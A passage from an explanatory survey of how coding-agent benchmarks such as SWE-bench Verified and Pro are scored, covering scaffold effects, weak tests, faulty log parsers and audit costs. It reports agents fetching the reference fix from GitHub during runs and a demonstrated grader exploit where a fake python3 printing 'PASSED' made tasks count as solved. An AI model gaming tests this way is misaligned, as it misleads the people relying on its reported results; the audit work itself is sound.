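With the smallest window, the modified version solved 34 tasks that the ordinary version missed and missed only 5 that the ordinary version solved. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though each version had only one run per task. Three other models also solved more tasks, improving from 22 to 53, from 16 to 25 and from 32 to 54. However, the ordinary version was a weak baseline, because Claude Code and OpenCode already shorten the conversation when it grows too long.

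These results are consistent with the gaps of about one point because a scaffold affects the score most when it removes or imposes a limit that stops the model from finishing. Fewer than 1% of Lewis's runs filled the largest context window, so shortening the conversation could help very few of them. On Terminal-Bench, more memory similarly raised the score once it let agents try approaches that the memory limit had ruled out.

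Liu and Han found such a limit in a commercial-scale comparison. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. In 34 attempts, a response reached the maximum length and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. Claude Code also had responses cut off, but it prompted the model to continue. With a higher maximum, OpenCode passed 99 of 146 attempts on the affected tasks, up from 86, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so a scaffold that is worse for one model may be better for another.

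An interval from −10.0 to +7.5 points does not show that two scaffolds are equal, because it includes effects as large as most of those that Vats and Golev measured. Studies of 50 or 80 tasks are too small to distinguish such effects from zero.

The strongest evidence for large scaffold effects comes from small models. *Pairing Matters* (2026) ran three of them in six scaffolds on 100 tasks, and each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 to 44 points, far more than rerunning would produce. Small models may need more help from a scaffold, but a poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can also produce gaps of this size. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

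*Pairing Matters* also reports that the best scaffold for each model solved 10 to 16 fewer tasks than all six scaffolds combined. Part of this gap is luck, because the combined figure gives the model six attempts at each task, as pass@6 would. The same caution applies to *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), which ran four small models in five scaffolds on 413 issues. With a Qwen model, two scaffolds solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. If a plain rerun changes 13% of verdicts, it would change about 54 of 413, or roughly 27 in each direction, so two runs of the same scaffold would probably differ by a similar amount.

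### Comparing models in different surroundings

Leaderboards often list each model with a different scaffold. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard that Snorkel AI published, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's developers. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Fable 5 ranks above GPT-5.5 by its Claude Code score and below it by its Terminus 2 score, but the stated margins of about 2 points make either order uncertain.

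Newer models' scores also differ between scaffolds, but the differences come from very few tasks. *Zero2Repo* (2026) asked agents to build 17 software projects from scratch. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, a difference of 18 percentage points. It completed four projects only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. Changing the scaffold changed three other models' totals by one to three tasks.

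Network access can distort a comparison between models more than most of these scaffold changes do. In Liu and Han's early runs, containers could reach the internet, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developers' fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Of the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The agents chose when to search, so the 25-point gap does not measure exactly how much the fix helped. Liu and Han discarded all of these scores and blocked the network for every run they reported.

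## Audits of the tests and of the scoring code

A patch can apply cleanly and run in a well-configured container but still get the wrong verdict because of a fault in the tests or in the code that reads their results. Auditors look for these errors by rechecking a benchmark's verdicts. Starting from solutions that passed can reveal only false passes, while starting from tasks that strong models keep failing mostly reveals false fails. The starting point therefore affects whether an audit makes a benchmark's scores look too high or too low.

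### More tests for HumanEval

Adequate tests accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus in 2023 to show that HumanEval's tests were too weak. The tool makes new test inputs by slightly changing existing ones, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. It gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests.

For `running_sum`, EvalPlus could shorten the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 until it was empty, which would expose the version that crashes on empty input.

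Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, explain that this method does not carry over to SWE-bench because a test for a large project needs more than a new input. It also has to go in the right file and import the right parts of the project, and someone first has to find them.

### Passing patches compared with the reference fix

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the pull request, so a model's patch can pass even if it breaks something that another test file checks. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often this happens. They took 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran all the test files in each project. They counted a patch as wrong if at least one test passed with the reference fix but failed with the patch. They repeated such tests 20 times with the reference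 fix to exclude unstable ones, and they ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces.

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the full test suites. In one of these patches, an agent had changed how Django encodes user session data. The tests from the pull request passed, but a test in another file showed that Django's existing decoding function could no longer read the result.

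This fault is easy to correct because the tests already exist. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that the developers' tests miss. It gives an LLM the model's patch and the reference fix and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

| Agent | Reported score (%) | Without patches that failed the full test suites (%) | Without patches that PatchDiff distinguished from the reference fix (%) |
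|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2 | 57.0 | 44.0 |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2 | 55.6 | 40.8 |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 49.2 | 38.6 |

The last column is too harsh, because a patch can differ from the reference fix without being wrong. For example, a fix for the bug in `running_cost` should produce totals with two decimal places. The reference fix might keep an exact total and round only what it yields, while a model's patch might round the total at every step. Both give 0.3 for prices of 0.1 and 0.2. For two prices of 0.004, the reference fix yields 0.0 and then 0.01, while the model's patch yields 0.0 twice. The bug report does not specify which is right.

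Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. They also criticise SWE-bench Verified's issues for being under-specified, which would explain much of the uncertainty. Combining the two methods, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which raises the reported scores by about 6 points.

### A log reader that took descriptions for names

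Even a good test has no effect if the harness misreads its result. SWE-bench uses a separate log reader for each project, which averages 23 lines of code and finds results by their pattern. Yu and colleagues found a fault in the one for Django. If a Django test has a description, its result takes up two lines of the log:

```text
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
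Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The log parser looked for lines ending in "... ok" and took the rest of the line as the test's name. It therefore recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test, which went onto the task's PASS_TO_PASS list. On another Django task, the parser misread 55 entries on the list.

A wrong test name often does no harm, because it appears both on the list and in the log of a later run. But if two tests share a description, the reader stores both results under one name and the second overwrites the first, so a patch could break the first test and still pass the task. A test that the reader misses entirely never gets onto a list, so it doesn't affect any verdict.

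The corrected reader checks whether the text has the form of a test name followed by a location in brackets. If not, it searches the preceding lines until it finds one that does. Corrected readers changed the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but only 79 patches, from 45 agents, went from passing to failing. That is about a third of a percentage point per agent on average.

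Yu and colleagues re-graded only patches that had originally passed, so their method could not detect correct patches that failed because the parser dropped a line.

### Why two sets of added tests disagree

UTBoost also adds tests. GPT-4o reads the issue, the existing tests and relevant parts of the project, then writes 61 versions of the new tests for each task. If the reference fix and a model's patch give different results on these tests, two researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak. They found 36 tasks with weak tests across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. In one, a function had to handle missing data in either of two columns, but the original test covered only rows where both values were missing. On the 26 of these tasks that are in SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed.

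Together, the new tests and the corrected log readers exposed 169 patches that had wrongly passed, which lowered scores by about 0.75 percentage points per agent. Eleven of the 45 leaderboard positions (24.4%) changed. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and now shares first place with devlo, which fell from 54.2%.

Yu later led a second project with a very different result. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-graded the 11,041 passing patches of the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of them, almost one in five. The average score fell by 14.56 percentage points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

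SWE-ABS works in several steps:

1. GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference fix and the developer's tests, and writes further tests.
2. It rewrites any test that depends on details of the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. Software finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for those that no test has run.
4. GPT-5 writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass the original tests. Three LLMs vote on whether each is really wrong.
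5. GPT-5 adds tests that reject the wrong patches, and loosens any test that rejects a patch the LLMs voted equivalent to the reference fix.

Yu and colleagues also ran UTBoost's tests on the same 11,041 patches, so differences between agents cannot explain the gap.

| Added tests | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Patches rejected | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.70 |
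| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with doubtful tests | 206 | 1,683 | 11.22 |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 251 | 2,184 | 14.56 |

The gap between UTBoost and SWE-ABS probably comes mainly from the information given to the model that writes the tests. SWE-ABS gives it the reference fix, and UTBoost does not. The tests from SWE-ABS's first step alone lowered the average score by 10.34 points, about 70% of the total drop. Adding tests for lines that had not run lowered it by another point, and using deliberately wrong patches lowered it by about 3 more. The choice of model also matters. On 50 tasks, GPT-5's tests lowered scores by 19.4 points and those of GLM-4.7, an open model, by 15.9. UTBoost used the much older GPT-4o.

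A model that has seen the reference fix can test the special cases the developer handled, but it can also mistake the developer's choices for requirements. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that, despite the second and fifth steps, 53 had tests that required such choices. They corrected these tests and kept the tasks. The corrected tests still rejected patches on 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). Some of them may therefore still be too specific, so 11.22 points is a safer figure than 14.56.

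One of their examples shows how hard the judgement can be. An issue asked Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The reference fix first converts the password to text, because environment variables must be text. The developer's test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. All 25 fail the new test, which uses non-text passwords. These patches are faulty for anyone who sets a numeric password, although the issue apparently did not mention that case.

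Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found mainly wrong logic (47%) and incomplete fixes (35%). The conference slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026) give 46% and 29%, with only moderate agreement between the people sorting the patches. Neither list has a category for patches that are correct but different, or for undecided cases, which made up two thirds of those Wang and colleagues inspected.

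Harder tasks did not have better tests. SWE-ABS lowered the average score by 16.46 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent at the time scored 45.89%.

Counting rank changes makes small effects look large. UTBoost's tests lowered the top 30 scores by only 0.70 points on average, but 24 of the 30 agents changed places because many were less than a point apart.

### Requirements that only the tests contain

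Stronger tests help only if they check something the task asked for. *Relic* (2026) gives the useful rule that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, an unusual JSON file is a fair hidden test, but a YAML file is a hidden requirement. For `running_sum`, it is fair to test a list of negative numbers, but not to expect a particular error message when the list contains a word, unless the task mentions it.

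OpenAI looked for hidden requirements in the tasks that its own model kept failing. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A further team checked every problem they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

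| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the implementation that the task does not state | 35.5 |
| Tests check additional functions that the task does not mention | 18.8 |
| Other faults | 5.1 |

In an example of the first fault, the task was to make Pylint, a code checker, read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. SWE-bench's filter for import errors was supposed to remove such tasks but evidently missed this one. In an example of the second fault, the pull request fixed three bugs in one function of the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

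The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of these could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had information that the issues did not give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in version 4.1. A hidden requirement can therefore favour a model trained on the project's later history over one that is equally good at programming but was not. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and runs only the 484 tasks that it has validated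 on its own infrastructure.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, agents inspected the project and ran tests, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

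Besides the two faults from the February audit, the reviewers looked for misleading prompts and for tests that check too little. Only tests that check too little make a task easier to pass, and they were a minority. The agents' review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers' review in 9.4%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the real share of broken tasks could be higher. But the engineers knew they were looking at suspicious tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

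Models can still pass some broken tasks. About a quarter of the benchmark's tasks are broken in ways that should make them hard to pass, not counting those whose tests check too little, but the best models were already scoring 80.3%. Some of these models must have guessed the unstated requirement, remembered the fix or found it online.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a panel of automated judges rated how far each task's tests go beyond its description. The panel flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Counting only significant cases, the figures are about 8% and 16%. Three engineers had reviewed each Verified task in 2024 to exclude such problems, which are evidently easy to overlook.

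### How many names a task should give away

The simplest fix for a hidden name is to put it in the task, but names can reveal how the developer organised the solution.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes giving the model only the names through which the tests and the new code interact. On SWE-bench Pro, this averages 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 in the benchmark's own descriptions. Longer lists can raise scores, particularly for open models on SWE-bench Pro, but this doesn't prove that the tests need the extra names. An open DeepSeek model solved 13 of 40 Java tasks with the short list and 12 to 15 with longer ones.

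A mismatched name is sometimes the agent's fault. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on software that they extend in several stages. In 236 of 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile, and the agent was responsible in 228 of them. The largest group of these (61.4%) had missing or wrongly defined names and types.

A new test can also be unfair, even if the old tests were fine, when the prompt leaves something unstated. *TestJack* (2026) looks for tests that the reference solution passes but models' apparently correct solutions fail. One task adds alerts to a program called Updo. The reference solution and the models' solutions differ on whether a counter has already returned to zero when the program reports a recovery. The prompt does not specify this, and the official tests reasonably do not check it. A test for it would fail solutions that did everything the prompt asked. By this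 standard, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, are under-specified. An LLM that has seen the reference solution could easily write an unfair test of this kind, which is another reason to treat SWE-ABS's larger figure with caution.

### Repairing 391 tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to correct SWE-bench Pro. In the last of several rounds of checks, an LLM agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix, and an LLM judge examined the failed attempts of four combinations of model and scaffold. The agent and the judge flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers then examined every flag. A final pass covered all the tasks. In total, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89.

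| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading code or container | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement that only the tests contain | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions that reveal the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions that contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests that miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers never changed a test to match the instructions. If the reference fix added a behaviour that a test checks, the instructions had to state it. In one task, the program had to report an application's name. Two of the four combinations returned `Sample.app`, as the instructions implied, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instructions state that the program should remove the `.app` ending. For each such repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the repaired instructions, and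 the team kept the repair only if this solution passed.

This blind check is better evidence of fairness than another opinion about the task's text, because it shows that a person can solve the task from that text. Each repaired task had only one new solution, so the check cannot show that every correct solution would pass.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest system tested, scores 87.2%. These scores are high partly because of which tasks were removed. One of the two audits started from the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 and concentrated on those tasks. Removing a faulty task that a model failed raises its score. The engineers also removed 33 tasks whose tests were too weak instead of writing better tests, so the new version may still contain weak tests that the audit did not detect.

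### Faults in the grading code

The first row of the table overstates how many tasks had wrong verdicts. For 223 of the 228 repaired tasks, the only individual change was to grading files, and many of these changes simply stopped the harness from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few. But several of the faults could reverse a verdict:

- The log reader for Jest, a JavaScript testing tool, dropped failures and assigned some tests to the wrong file. The correction affected 47 tasks.
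- On 16 of the removed tasks, the FAIL_TO_PASS list named a whole test file, so an unrelated failure in that file could fail a correct patch.
- A Python testing tool started as many as 128 parallel workers for small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran".
- Python saves compiled copies of code and reuses them if the source file appears unchanged. After an agent had set its changes aside and restored them, an old copy could survive, and the harness tested the original code instead of the fix.

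The first fault produces false passes, and the others produce false fails. None has anything to do with how the model formatted its answer.

The original harness also graded each solution in the container where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that replaced that container's `python3` program with one that prints "PASSED". The harness counted the task as solved, though the script had not edited any source file. Their new harness applies the agent's changes as a patch in a fresh container and grades them there.

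Finally, they confirmed that the reference fix passes on all 642 tasks and that an empty patch fails on all of them. This check takes little effort and every harness should pass it, but it would not catch a log parser that drops failures only when a patch is partly right.

In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,638 GitHub issues from 57 evaluation harnesses for machine-learning models, only some of which are coding harnesses. They used an LLM to sort the issues by cause, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of 377. Of the 16,560 relevant issues, 8.3% concerned code that runs but computes a wrong result. Such code was the most common cause among issues about the scoring stage (25.9%), followed by missing checks on inputs or outputs (22.5%).

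In harnesses that test a single ability, including those for code correctness, 16.8% of all issues were about wrong results, twice the overall rate. These percentages are shares of the issues users report, which include requests for new features, so they don't measure how many published scores are wrong. They probably understate scoring errors, because users notice a crash more easily than a score that is two points off. Only 8.8% of the harnesses can warn users that a score has dropped between runs.

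### The size of each error

| Error | Benchmark | Size | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread logs | SWE-bench Verified | Scores about 0.35 points too high | Yu and colleagues, UTBoost |
| Weak tests, found with GPT-4o's tests | SWE-bench Verified | Scores about 0.4 points too high | Yu and colleagues, UTBoost |
| Existing test files not run | SWE-bench Verified | Scores 3.8 to 5.2 points too high | Wang and colleagues |
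| Weak tests, found with GPT-5's tests | SWE-bench Verified | Scores 11 to 15 points too high | Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS |
| Faulty tests or descriptions | SWE-bench Verified | At least 16% of tasks | OpenAI |
| Broken tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 27% to 34% of tasks | OpenAI |

The last two rows are in faulty tasks, while the others are in points. A faulty task lowers a model's score only if the tests rejected the model's correct solution, and OpenAI did not report how often that happened. Adding up the points in the other rows would count some errors twice, because several audits could reject the same patch.

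False passes and false fails can cancel out in a score even when many verdicts are wrong. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. If 39 of the passing solutions are wrong and 50 of the failing ones are correct, the model actually solved 361 tasks, or 72.2%. The score is off by only about 2 points, although 89 of the 500 verdicts are wrong. The errors may cancel to different degrees for different models, so two models with the same score can have quite different abilities.

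Extraction rules changed some older open models' scores by more than any error in this table did. But format repair cannot correct these errors, because they occur even when the format is perfect.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Audits like these depend on saved records. Yu and colleagues could re-grade patches from 2024 because agents' developers had submitted them to a public collection, and they had to leave out agents with no submitted patches. One remedy would be to publish leaderboards only with enough records for an outsider to repeat the grading of every answer. For a coding benchmark, these records would include the raw output, each repair the harness made to it, the patch finally applied, the complete test log, and the versions of the tests, harness and container image.

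*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that the original SWE-bench paper does not give a version for the benchmark or its grading software. A reader therefore needs another source to learn whether a SWE-bench score came from a harness with the faulty log reader.

Keeping the records should cost little, since most of them are text that the harness has already produced. Checking them costs more, and the price depends mainly on how much of the work people do:

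| Audit | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests | About $1.60 per task for GPT-4o, or $800 for 500 tasks, and 300 hours of computing |
| SWE-ABS's tests | About $5 per task that it strengthened, or $1,250 for 251 tasks |
| Review of the 200 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 404 hours of engineers' time |

The engineers spent about two hours on each flagged task. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, their work cost roughly $40,000, which is far more than the automated audits cost but small for a benchmark that companies use to advertise their models. Both automated audits also needed people to review the results, and the dollar figures don't include that time.

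Contamination is harder to avoid. Test logs reveal the hidden tests and passing patches reveal solutions, so public audit records could end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI recommends putting benchmark data behind passwords and filtering it out of training data. Leaderboard operators could also give the records to independent auditors immediately and publish them only after replacing the tasks.
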